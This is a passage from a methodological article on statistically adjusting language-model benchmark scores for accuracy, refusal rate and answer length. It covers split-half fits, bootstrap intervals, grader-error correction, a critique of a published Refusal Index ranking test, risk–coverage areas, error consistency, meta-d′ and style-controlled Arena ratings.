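For C/A, s is q(1 − q)/[c(1 − c)], where q is the true C/A. With c at 0.10 and q at 0.20, s is 1.78. Even if C/A doesn't depend on c, the fitted slope in the close field is 0.33 × 1.78, or 0.59. If two models have the same C/A and true rates 0.06 apart, this spurious slope would give the less accurate one a residual 0.036 higher. Shared errors can also hide a real trend. If C/A fell by 0.89 for each unit of c, the fitted slope would be zero.

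Li and Ni's remedy is to take the two measures from separate runs. Running a language model twice on the same questions would not be enough, because the luck of which questions are on the test is the same both times. The evaluator has to separate the questions:

1. Divide the questions at random into halves A and B.
2. Compute each model's rate on A and its score on B, then fit the curve and subtract it.
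3. Swap the halves and do the same again.
4. Average each model's two residuals, and repeat with many random divisions to reduce the luck of any one split.

Using only half the questions makes the rate noisier. Its reliability falls from λ to λ/(2 − λ), by the Spearman–Brown formula.

| C/A in the close field, 200 questions | Same questions | Split halves |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the rate | 0.67 | 0.50 |
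| Fitted slope if the true slope is 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Fitted slope if the true slope is 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.89 |

Splitting removes the false trend in the second row, but in the third row it leaves half of a real effect in the residual. The true slope in the third row equals s, so sampling errors only move models along the line, and using the same questions gives the right answer. The F-score is close to this case because its formula makes it rise with c whether the rise in c is real or due to chance. With thousands of questions and a wide spread of models, both the false trend and the error caused by splitting are small.

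For a straight line, the two halves can also recover the true slope:

b = cov(score on B, rate on A) / cov(rate on B, rate on A)

The denominator estimates the variance of the true rates, because the errors in the two halves are unrelated. If there are few models or their rates are similar, the denominator can be near zero, which makes the estimate as unstable as the correlations that Li and Ni tried to correct.

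### Intervals for the residual

The score is also noisy, and subtracting the curve makes noise a larger share of the variance. If noise is 5% of a score's variance and the curve removes 80% of the variance, none of it noise, then noise is 25% of what remains. In the SimpleQA results, Pan and colleagues' confidence intervals imply that noise accounts for less than 1% of the variance in c across the 16 models but roughly a tenth of the variance in RI, so the noise in RI is the bigger concern on a test of that size.

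A bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data, can put an interval around a residual:

1. Take the model being judged out of the baseline set, as in leave-one-out fitting.
2. Draw the same number of baseline models at random with replacement. If the set includes several models from one developer, draw whole developers.
3. Draw the same number of questions with replacement, and use that draw for every model. For RI, keep each question's first-pass and forced answers together.
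4. Recompute every rate and score, including those of the judged model.
5. Refit the curve. If the data determined its direction, choose the direction again.
6. Subtract the new curve from the judged model's new score.
7. Repeat at least 1,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the residuals.

With split halves, the evaluator should divide the questions first and then resample within each half. Otherwise copies of one question can end up in both halves and reintroduce the shared error.

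Fitting the curve once and resampling only the judged model's answers makes the residual's interval too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the expected score. For example, Qwen3-235B has a C/A of 0.59 on SimpleQA, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.61. A straight line through the other 15 models gives an expected C/A of 0.42 and a residual of +0.17. With the line held fixed, the interval for the residual runs from about +0.16 to +0.19. The expected value has a standard error of 0.11 by the textbook formula for a fitted line. Including it widens the interval to between −0.08 and +0.41, so these 15 models are not enough to tell whether Qwen3-235B is above the line.

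The bootstrap measures variability but doesn't correct bias, so the effect left by a noisy rate stays in every resample. It is also unreliable for the height of an isotonic curve at a single point, even in large samples, so its intervals for isotonic residuals are only a rough guide. At the top of the range, the end effect can make these intervals misleadingly short.

Whether to resample the questions depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. If the claim is about the fixed set, only the randomness in a model's replies counts as noise, and the evaluator should resample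 repeated replies to each question. The choice of questions also counts as noise when the claim is about judgement in general, so the evaluator should then resample the questions too. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Asking each question several times reduces only the noise from inconsistent replies. Suppose half of the variance at c = 0.10 comes from differences between questions and half from inconsistent replies. Asking each of 200 questions five times would then lower the error variance from 0.00045 to 0.00027 and raise λ in the close field from 0.67 to 0.77. The actual split varies by task. Models averaged about 83% on both a table-reading task and a logical-fallacy task in a reasoning benchmark, but NIST found their replies to any one question more consistent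 on the table-reading task.

Keller and colleagues separate these two sources with generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the logit of the probability of a correct answer is the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties are drawn from a normal distribution. They applied the approach to 22 AI models on three benchmarks. When its assumptions hold, it gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than plain averages do. An evaluator could in principle put the rate and the score into one mixed model and relate the score to the estimated true rate, but the shortage of AI models would be a problem here too, as it is for structural equation modelling.

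### Mistakes by the grader

Resampling can't reveal grading errors, because it copies each misgraded answer along with its grade. In the RI experiments, a program searched for an exact refusal phrase, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the remaining replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its instructions class an answer as not attempted if it lacks essential information but doesn't contradict the right answer, so some vague answers count as refusals.

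Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the bias for a grader with two categories. If it accepts a right answer with probability q₁ and rejects a wrong one with probability q₀, then a model with true accuracy θ has an expected graded accuracy of

(q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

With q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.7, a true accuracy of 0.10 is measured as 0.36 and one of 0.95 as 0.87, so low accuracies are overestimated and high ones are underestimated.

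Refusals complicate this, because a grader can mistake a wrong answer for a right one only if the model gave an answer. Gemma-3-12B answered about 79% of SimpleQA wrongly, so if a grader misgraded 2% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, the model's c would rise by about 0.015, nearly a third of its reported 0.05. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 93% of the questions, so the same grader would raise its c by less than 0.001. The grader would make models that rarely refuse look more accurate, and adding questions would not remove this bias.

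An evaluator can correct the grades before computing any score. Lee and colleagues use the Rogan–Gladen formula, which solves the equation above for θ:

θ = (graded accuracy + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With three categories, the evaluator hand-checks a sample and records how often the grader puts answers from each true category into each graded category. These rates form a three-by-three matrix M, where graded shares = M × true shares, so multiplying the graded shares by the inverse of M recovers the true shares. RI needs this correction in each cell of its two-by-two table.

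The hand-checked sample adds its own uncertainty. For a model that attempts all of 2,000 questions, with c at 0.10 and q₀ at 0.98, sampling the questions contributes a standard error of about 0.007, and estimating q₀ from 200 wrong answers contributes about 0.009. At low accuracy, nearly all the calibration error comes from q₀, so most of the hand-checking should go to wrong answers. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten right and ten wrong answers to decide the split. The bootstrap should resample the hand-checked answers as well.

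One calibration sample may not serve every model, because one model's style may fool a grader more easily than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this variation between models as the main risk of shared calibration, and also warns that small calibration sets can make corrected estimates unstable. If hand-checking every model is impractical, the evaluator can compute bounds. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, reports that grader error was the largest source of uncertainty its developers had observed, ahead of the choice of prompts and the randomness of replies. It derives upper and lower limits for each score from the grader's two error rates. To apply this approach to a residual, the evaluator refits the curve with the grader's error rates at both ends of their plausible range, varying them separately for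 each model, and checks whether the residual changes sign.

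## A published test: do factuality scores still rank models consistently?

Pan and colleagues used isotonic residuals to test how consistently RI and the usual scores rank models. Their published numbers support part of their conclusion, but several of them can't be right.

The eight settings were SimpleQA under its four prompts, PreciseWikiQA and the three FaithEval tests. In each setting, Pan and colleagues ranked the models by each score and then by that score's residuals. For each score and each set of residuals, they then measured how well the eight rankings agreed.

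### Kendall's W and winner entropy

Kendall's W measures agreement over the whole ranking. With n models and m settings, let Rᵢ be the sum of model i's ranks and R̄ the average of those sums. Then

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / [m²(n³ − n)]

If all the settings rank the models identically, the sums are as far apart as possible and W is 1. If every model has the same sum, W is 0. Here is an invented example with three models and four settings.

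| Setting | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum of ranks | 5 | 8 | 11 |

The average sum is 8, the squared deviations add up to 18, and W is 12 × 18 / (16 × 24), or 0.56.

Winner entropy looks only at first place. If pᵢ is the share of settings in which model i ranks first, then

winner entropy = −Σ pᵢ logₙ(pᵢ)

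It is 0 when the same model always wins and 1 when all the models win equally often, so lower values mean more agreement. In the example, A wins three settings and B wins one, which gives 0.51.

### The results

Each cell below gives W, with winner entropy in brackets.

| Score | No adjustment | c removed | r removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-answer rate | 0.87 (0.00) | 0.00 (1.00) | 0.48 (0.48) | 0.39 (1.00) |
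| Refusal rate | 0.86 (0.18) | 0.44 (0.61) | 0.00 (1.00) | 0.30 (1.00) |
| C/A | 0.69 (0.33) | 0.63 (0.61) | 0.40 (0.48) | 0.37 (0.61) |
| F-score | 0.90 (0.00) | 0.10 (0.18) | 0.48 (0.48) | 0.39 (0.52) |
| Weighted score | 0.87 (0.33) | 0.60 (0.33) | 0.25 (0.37) | 0.32 (0.61) |
| RI | 0.47 (0.47) | 0.50 (0.33) | 0.35 (0.61) | 0.49 (0.37) |
| Random rankings | 0.25 (0.61) | 0.25 (0.61) | 0.25 (0.61) | 0.25 (0.61) |

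Before any adjustment, RI ranks the models less consistently than every other score. Pan and colleagues base their case on the adjusted scores, concluding that RI stays highly stable when the effect of either accuracy or refusal rate is removed, while the other scores fall to "near-random stability".

That is a fair description of the F-score, whose W falls from 0.90 to 0.10 once c is removed. It doesn't fit C/A, whose W drops only from 0.69 to 0.63, or the weighted score, whose W is still 0.60. Both stay above RI's 0.50, but their residuals still contain r, so the higher values aren't evidence of judgement.

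RI does worst when r is removed. Its W falls to 0.35, below the F-score's 0.48 and C/A's 0.40, and its winner entropy equals the random value. The table's random W is 0.25, so RI's margin over random shrinks from 0.22 to 0.10. Only the weighted score falls to the random W.

RI has the highest W only when both rates are removed, at 0.49 against 0.30 to 0.39 for the other five scores. This column matters most because those scores depend only on c and r.

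### How many models and settings?

The random row doesn't match the stated design. W is tied to the average Spearman correlation between pairs of settings, ρ̄, by

W = [1 + (m − 1)ρ̄] / m

Random rankings have an average correlation of 0, so their expected W is 1/m. For eight settings that is 0.125. The printed 0.25 is the value for four. (The appendix also equates a W of 0 with random rankings, but a W of 0 needs the rankings to cancel out exactly.)

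Pan and colleagues tested 16 models in total but don't state how many they included in the ranking test. The table below compares some possible numbers. The significance threshold comes from treating m(n − 1)W as a chi-squared variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Models | Settings | Expected W, random | W needed for significance at 5% | Expected winner entropy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
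| 16 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The approximation is a little strict for small tables, and the exact threshold in the last row is about 0.55. That row is also the only one close to the printed random values of 0.25 and 0.61. Five is also a plausible number of models, because Pan and colleagues report results for only five models on the hallucination benchmarks and five in the four-prompt comparison. Four models apparently appear in both.

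The random row and the rows above it probably come from tables of different sizes. The unadjusted scores have winner entropies of 0.00, 0.18, 0.33 and 0.47. If each setting has one outright winner, the only combination of up to 16 models and eight settings that can produce all four values is eight models in eight settings, with the wins split 8–0, 7–1, 4–4 and 4–3–1.

The statistical significance of RI's four W values depends on the number of models and settings. All four would be significant with eight models and eight settings, but none would be with five models and four settings.

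Assuming eight models and eight settings still doesn't explain every number. No division of eight wins among eight models gives an entropy of 0.37, 0.48 or 0.61, although ties for first place might. The F-score's result with c removed is harder to explain. Its entropy of 0.18 means that one model came first in seven of the eight settings. Even if that model came last in the eighth, W would be at least 0.19, but the table lists 0.10.

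### Residuals that should be zero

In the column with both rates removed, W should be 0 for the correct-answer rate, because an additive fit can match that rate exactly with the curve f(c) = c and a flat curve for r. Every residual is then zero, and all the models tie in every setting. The table has 0.39 instead. W should also be 0 for the refusal rate, but the table has 0.30. The weighted score is a sum of one part for c and one for r, so its W should be 0 too, provided that both curves run in the right direction, but the table has 0.32.

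The most likely cause is the tiny error left when the additive fit stops early. Ranking ignores the size of a gap, so a difference of a trillionth separates two models as well as a difference of 0.1 does. The algorithm may stop at similar points for similar data, which would make the order of these errors partly repeatable. The two rates have a winner entropy of 1.00 in this column, the value when all the models tie, so the code may have treated these tiny differences as ties when finding winners but not when calculating W.

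Whatever the cause, residuals with no information in them reached a W of 0.39, which is a more realistic noise floor for this column than 0.25. The F-score (0.39) and C/A (0.37) don't exceed it. RI exceeds it by 0.10, which is not a wide margin, because random rankings give W a standard deviation of 0.06 with eight models in eight settings and 0.15 with five models in four settings.

Part of RI's residual could also be variation that the fit failed to remove, because two rising curves can reproduce almost any set of scores from one model's four SimpleQA runs. Pan and colleagues don't give the directions of the curves they fitted for RI.

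### A ceiling on within-model residuals

Pan and colleagues describe fitting the curves within each model, across its settings. Each model's residuals then average zero, which limits how well the rankings can agree. If model A had a higher residual than model B in all eight settings, A's average would have to be higher too, but both averages are zero. B must therefore beat A at least once, and the same goes for every pair. The closest agreement this allows is one order in seven settings and the exact reverse in the eighth, which gives

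W = (6/8)² = 0.56

With c removed, the value is 0.63 for C/A and 0.60 for the weighted score. If the fit was done separately for each model and covered these eight settings, neither value is possible unless rounding errors broke ties. A single fit across all models would allow both values, so the apparent misprint in the appendix may describe what the code did.

If the curves were fitted within each model, the random row needs changing again. A model that ranks high in some settings would then have to rank low in others, so random scores would give residuals with an expected W close to 0, not 0.25 or 0.125.

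### Agreement between different datasets

The eight settings also overlap. Four use the same SimpleQA questions. The FaithEval tests with contradictory passages or missing answers lack the correct answers needed to calculate RI, so Pan and colleagues mixed each half and half with PreciseWikiQA, which means three settings draw on that dataset. The usual significance test assumes independent rankings, a condition also stated in the documentation for NAG's routine for calculating W, *g08daf (concordance_kendall)*.

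Suppose a score ranks the models identically under all four SimpleQA prompts and at random in the other four settings. Of the 28 pairs of settings, six have a correlation of 1 and the other 22 average 0, so ρ̄ is 0.21 and W is 0.31. With eight models and eight settings, that W would pass the test, even though the score ranks the models consistently on only one set of questions.

The published RI values allow a direct check on the other four settings, for five models.

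| Model | PreciseWikiQA | Contradicts known facts | Contradicts itself | Lacks the answer | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 11 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 10 |

W is 0.21, slightly below the average for random rankings across four settings. Llama has the highest RI when the passage contradicts known facts and the lowest when the passage contradicts itself, while Mistral Large shows the reverse. These results give no sign that the rankings agree, though five models are too few to rule out moderate agreement.

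The overall W of 0.47 is a little more encouraging. If it comes from eight settings, ρ̄ is 0.39. Even if the four SimpleQA rankings agree perfectly, the other 22 pairs of rankings would still average about 0.23, so RI would carry over between datasets to some degree. The W of 0.47 is for RI before any adjustment.

### What the experiment supports

The F-score finding is the most believable, although the exact value of 0.10 is in doubt. The F-score's stable rankings come mostly from accuracy, which agrees with its near-perfect isotonic fit on c. The table also suggests that removing accuracy only slightly reduces RI's consistency, which was moderate to begin with.

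This table doesn't show that RI's rankings are independent of the refusal rate, given the drop to 0.35. It also doesn't establish that RI has a stable component beyond both rates, since there is no trustworthy noise floor to compare the 0.49 with. RI may well have such a component. The stronger evidence for it is that RI changes little when only the prompt changes, which doesn't depend on this table.

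The authors' source code might resolve some of this quickly, by showing which models went in and how the fit grouped them. A rerun could settle the rest:

1. Run all 16 models in every setting and publish the counts of right, wrong and refused answers from both passes.
2. Use one prompt per dataset to measure agreement between datasets, and report agreement between prompts separately. Add datasets that share no questions.
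3. Fit one curve per setting across the models, so that a model can be above expectation everywhere, and fix each curve's direction in advance.
4. Round residuals below a small tolerance to zero and give tied models their average rank. Then confirm that c, r and the weighted score get a W of 0 when both rates are removed.
5. Shuffle each score among the models within each setting, leaving c and r in place, then refit and recalculate W. Several thousand repeats give the noise floor for each cell of the table.
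6. Resample whole developers to put an interval around RI's W and its lead over the other scores.

The fifth step matters most. If RI's W with both rates removed is higher than in at least 95% of the shuffles, on datasets that share no questions, then RI ranks models by something that neither rate explains and that carries over from one test to another. If RI passes only when the four SimpleQA prompts count as separate settings, its stability is limited to that one set of questions.

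## Other ways to take accuracy or refusal rate out of a score

That ranking test was difficult largely because it had only a few models and settings to fit curves on. Some other methods calculate the expected score from a formula, so they need no baseline set. Others estimate the covariate's effect from thousands of individual answers.

### Comparing models at equal refusal rates

An evaluator can remove the effect of caution by setting the same refusal rate for every model. Each model answers every question and gives its confidence in each answer, or the evaluator estimates that confidence by asking each question repeatedly. The evaluator then discards the same share of each model's answers, starting with the least confident, and compares the error rates among the rest.

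In research on selective classification, which studies classifiers that may decline to answer, coverage is the share of questions answered (1 − r) and selective risk is the error rate among those answers (1 − C/A). A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible cut-off. In the two-prompt example, the model has a selective risk of 0.50 at a coverage of 0.8 and 0.40 at a coverage of 0.5, so both runs are points on the same curve. If the model would get 3 of the last 20 questions right, as assumed earlier, the curve ends at a risk of 0.57 at full coverage.

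Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, summarized the curve by its area, AURC, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Lower is better. An inaccurate model has a large area even if its confidence is perfect, so they subtracted the smallest area possible at the model's overall error rate, e:

excess-AURC = AURC − AURC*,  where  AURC* ≈ e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

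The area is smallest when every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one. The selective risk is then zero until coverage reaches 1 − e, and the formula gives the area under the rest of the curve. The paper's example classifier, which sorted small pictures into 100 categories, had an error rate of about 0.29 when it labelled everything and 0.06 when it labelled only the half it was most confident about. Its AURC* was 0.048.

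For the two-prompt model, e is 0.57 and AURC* is 0.207. If its confidence is uninformative within each of the three groups of questions (answered under both prompts, under one, or under neither), its AURC is 0.445 and its excess-AURC is 0.238. Excess-AURC would be 0 for a perfect ordering and 0.363 for a random one. The choice of prompt doesn't affect the score, because it only moves the model along the curve.

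Subtracting the best area doesn't remove the effect of accuracy, though. The next table shows three imaginary models whose confidence is random.

| Error rate | AURC | AURC* | Excess-AURC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.153 | 0.347 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.670 | 0.230 | 0.5 |

None of the three can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but their excess-AURCs differ more than threefold. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found this dependence on accuracy, and attributes it to AURC itself, which gives too much weight to confident errors. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives a formula for this weight. Each wrong answer adds −ln(u) to the average, where u is the share of answers with higher confidence.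 An error at the top 1% mark adds 4.6, and one at the median adds 0.69.

In one of Traub and colleagues' comparisons, a method with higher accuracy and a better ordering got a worse AURC because of a few confident errors, which were on ambiguous or mislabeled images. Questions with a faulty answer key would presumably worsen a language model's AURC in the same way.

They propose replacing selective risk with the wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is 1 − c − r. The area under this new curve, AUGRC, is

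AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

where a is the accuracy when the model answers everything. An error at the top 1% mark now counts only twice as much as one at the median. The change matters in practice, since it altered the top three of 13 confidence methods on five of six image datasets. The second term is the best possible area, and subtracting it leaves (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a), which still depends on accuracy. Dividing by a(1 − a) fixes that but leaves only 1 − AUROC, so an evaluator who wants to measure only the ordering may as well report AUROC.

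An area also averages over refusal rates that nobody would use. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected quality when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random, so refusing 95% of questions counts as much as refusing 5%. If the application fixes a refusal rate, the selective risk at that rate is more useful. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies selective prediction to identifying molecules, also reports the coverage a model can reach at a target error rate.

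Comparing models at equal refusal rates is the best choice when the evaluator has a confidence for every answer and wants to remove only the effect of caution. It requires no baseline set and no assumption about a curve's shape. Without confidences, the evaluator can run each model under several prompts to get a few points on its curve, but can then compare two models only over the range of refusal rates that both reach.

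### Subtracting what chance predicts

Some scores measure how often two models agree, and accurate models agree often even if they have nothing else in common. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image classifiers and people, corrects for this. Two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

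c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

and error consistency is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the models reach:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

This is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, applied to right and wrong answers. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of questions, and two with 50% accuracy agree on 50%. (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives figures of 81% and 25%, which leave out the questions that both models get wrong.) Two models with 90% accuracy that agree on 91% of questions have k = 0.5, as do two with 50% accuracy that agree on 75%.

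The same formula can compare a model's refusals with its errors. Here the model "agrees" with itself when it refuses a question it would have got wrong or answers one correctly. The two-prompt example gives these results:

| | Lenient prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, would have been wrong | 17 | 37 |
| Answered correctly | 40 | 30 |
| Observed agreement | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Expected by chance | 0.46 | 0.50 |
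| Kappa | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Highest possible kappa | 0.32 | 0.86 |

Kappa rises by more than half although the model's ordering of the questions is the same under both prompts. Kappa can reach 1 only if the refusal rate equals the share of questions the model would get wrong, and under the lenient prompt the two are far apart. Kappa therefore corrects for chance agreement but not for differences in refusal rate. The Refusal Index is the better measure for removing those differences, and it is nearly the same under both prompts here (0.51 and 0.50).

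Pairs of models have the same ceiling. Two models with accuracies of 20% and 80% can agree on at most 40% of two-option questions, so their k can't exceed 0.12. (An appendix example in which Goel and colleagues give such a pair a k of 0.26 assumes 50% agreement, which is impossible.)

Error consistency also treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), counts only identical answers. For questions with m options, its expected agreement is

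c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each picks according to its own probabilities. If the probabilities aren't available, the evaluator can use each model's chosen option.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly. They are both right on 45 questions and both wrong on 25, so their error consistency is 0.38. CAPA also depends on which wrong options they pick. It is 0.32 if they pick the same wrong option on 15 of those 25 questions, and 0.15 if they do so on only 5.

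Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Across nine judges and 39 models, the judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with CAPA. Much of this correlation came from accuracy, because weak models resemble a capable judge less and also deserve lower scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but all remained significant. So although CAPA subtracts the agreement that the models' accuracies would produce by chance, the researchers still needed an ordinary regression to remove the rest of accuracy's effect.

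"Chance" here also means that each model's errors fall at random over the questions. If two models both get 90% of the easy half of a test right and 10% of the hard half, and their errors are otherwise unrelated, k is still 0.64, because the same questions are hard for both.

Subtracting chance agreement is better when the score measures agreement between two models and their accuracies are similar. It needs only two models, but also each model's result on every question.

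### Modelling where confidence comes from

AUROC can depend on accuracy even though its formula has no accuracy term. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, explains why. In a two-choice task, such as saying whether a faint pattern is present, a person uses the same noisy evidence to choose an answer and to judge how confident to be, so stronger evidence improves both the choice and the confidence judgment.

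The theory measures performance by

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the person says "present" when the pattern is there, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say it when it isn't. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of 2. An unbiased person who uses all the evidence when judging confidence would have an AUROC of about 0.80 at a d′ of 2 (84% correct) but about 0.66 at a d′ of 1 (69% correct), solely because the task is harder.

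Meta-d′ adjusts for this in three steps:

1. For each level of confidence, find the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers at or above it.
2. Find the value of d′ at which someone who used all the evidence would produce the closest match to those shares. This is meta-d′.
3. Divide it by the actual d′ to get the M-ratio, or subtract d′ to get M-diff.

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answers. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75 and M-diff is −0.5. If the task becomes easier and both values double, the M-ratio stays at 0.75 but M-diff falls to −1.0. At most one of the two adjustments can therefore be independent of task performance, and finding out which works better requires testing them on data.

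Rahnev tested this on three datasets with 20, 466 and 484 people, who each did easy and hard versions of a task. He also applied the same two adjustments to four older measures, using the theory to calculate the expected value of each. The table shows how much each measure changed from the hardest to the easiest version, in standard deviations, averaged over the datasets.

| Measure | Unadjusted | Divided by the expected value | Expected value subtracted |
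|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | −0.18 | −0.58 |
| AUROC of confidence | 2.29 | −0.39 | −0.49 |
| Gamma (rank correlation) | 2.95 | −0.11 | −0.39 |
| Phi (ordinary correlation) | 1.34 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| Gap in average confidence, right minus wrong | 1.81 | −0.23 | −0.55 |

Subtracting the theory's prediction overcorrected for every measure in every dataset. The theory predicts a larger rise on easy tasks than people actually show, so subtraction makes them look worse as the task gets easier. Division overcorrected too, but by less. A curve fitted to data has the advantage of estimating the actual rise, provided there are enough models to fit it to. Two other measures, which directly model the noise in confidence, changed by −0.29 and +0.06, though the second was much less precise than the others.

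Gamma, the measure closest in form to the Refusal Index, depended on task performance the most, so the index is worth testing on separate sets of easy and hard questions.

*Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021), however, analysed data from 6,912 people and concluded that no measure then available, including the M-ratio, was independent of task performance. The adjusted measures are also noisy. When Rahnev compared the same people's results on different days, with 400 trials a day, the M-ratio had a reliability of only 0.42, while the unadjusted gap in average confidence had a reliability of 0.75.

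Researchers have started to apply these measures to language models. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends meta-d′ whenever the task allows it, but acknowledges the recent challenges to the M-ratio's independence. This is a serious restriction because *SimpleQA* and similar tests ask open-ended questions, which have no hits or false alarms, so d′ has no clear meaning. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) treats the M-ratio as undefined for such questions and instead measures how much information a model's confidence carries about whether its answer is correct. Across four models and 224,000 trials, the highest value was 1.98 times the lowest, and accuracy didn't predict the differences.

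An earlier version of the same paper reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. Most of that relationship came from the program that marked the answers, which had a bias related to answer length that differed between models. The relationship disappeared after the answers were marked again. No adjustment for accuracy would have revealed this problem, because the accuracy figures were wrong.

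Results can also vary by subject. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Cacioli that found large differences between four areas of knowledge within each of four models. That work used TriviaQA, whose questions are open-ended, so the objection above applies to its M-ratios. The differences are still a reason to report results by subject.

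The M-ratio is preferable for true-or-false or other two-choice questions when each answer comes with a confidence. It can be calculated for a single model, but judging by Rahnev's results for people, it needs at least 100 questions and preferably several hundred. It becomes unstable when the model does little better than guessing, because it divides by d′, which is then close to zero.

### Putting the covariate inside the scoring model

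The methods so far adjust finished scores. An evaluator with data on individual answers can instead include the covariate in the regression that produces the score.

An early example is AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. A model could raise its win rate just by writing longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which *RainbowPO* (2024) describes as a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. In simplified form:

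logit P(win) = model effect + instruction effect + length effect

The corrected score is the average predicted win rate with the length effect set to zero. According to *RainbowPO*, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. Length can still affect the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by asking it for responses of different lengths.

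Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows users two anonymous answers and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and predicts each vote from the difference between the two strengths. LMSYS (2024), the group then behind the leaderboard, published a version with style control in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, give the formula, which for two answers A and B is

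logit P(A wins) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z terms are differences in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The length term divides the difference by the two answers' combined length, so a 20-token difference counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The regression estimates every β and γ together.

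Suppose A's answers are always 600 tokens long and B's are always 200, so z₁ is 0.5. Suppose also that the length coefficient γ₁ is 0.5 (an invented value). Length then adds 0.25 to A's logit, which by itself would give A a 56% win rate. If A wins 56% of its votes against B and the two format their answers alike, they are equally strong after adjusting for length.

In the 2024 data, length mattered far more than formatting. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most frontier models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

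This approach has an advantage over fitting a curve to finished scores, because a model that is both better and wordier than the rest doesn't distort the estimated effect of length just by being better. Each model has its own β, so the regression estimates that effect from how the votes change when the same pair of models writes longer or shorter answers. This is like the earlier fit with a separate level for each model, but it uses single votes instead of whole runs. In the invented example, the lengths never vary, so the votes between A and B could not separate length from strength, and γ₁ would have to come from other pairs.

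The main weakness is that a longer answer may also be a better one. Li and colleagues note that step-by-step reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. They describe their analysis as observational and suggest randomized trials as a remedy. The formula also assumes that style has the same effect for every model and every kind of question, which can be false. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard in August 2025 after finding that style affected votes differently there.

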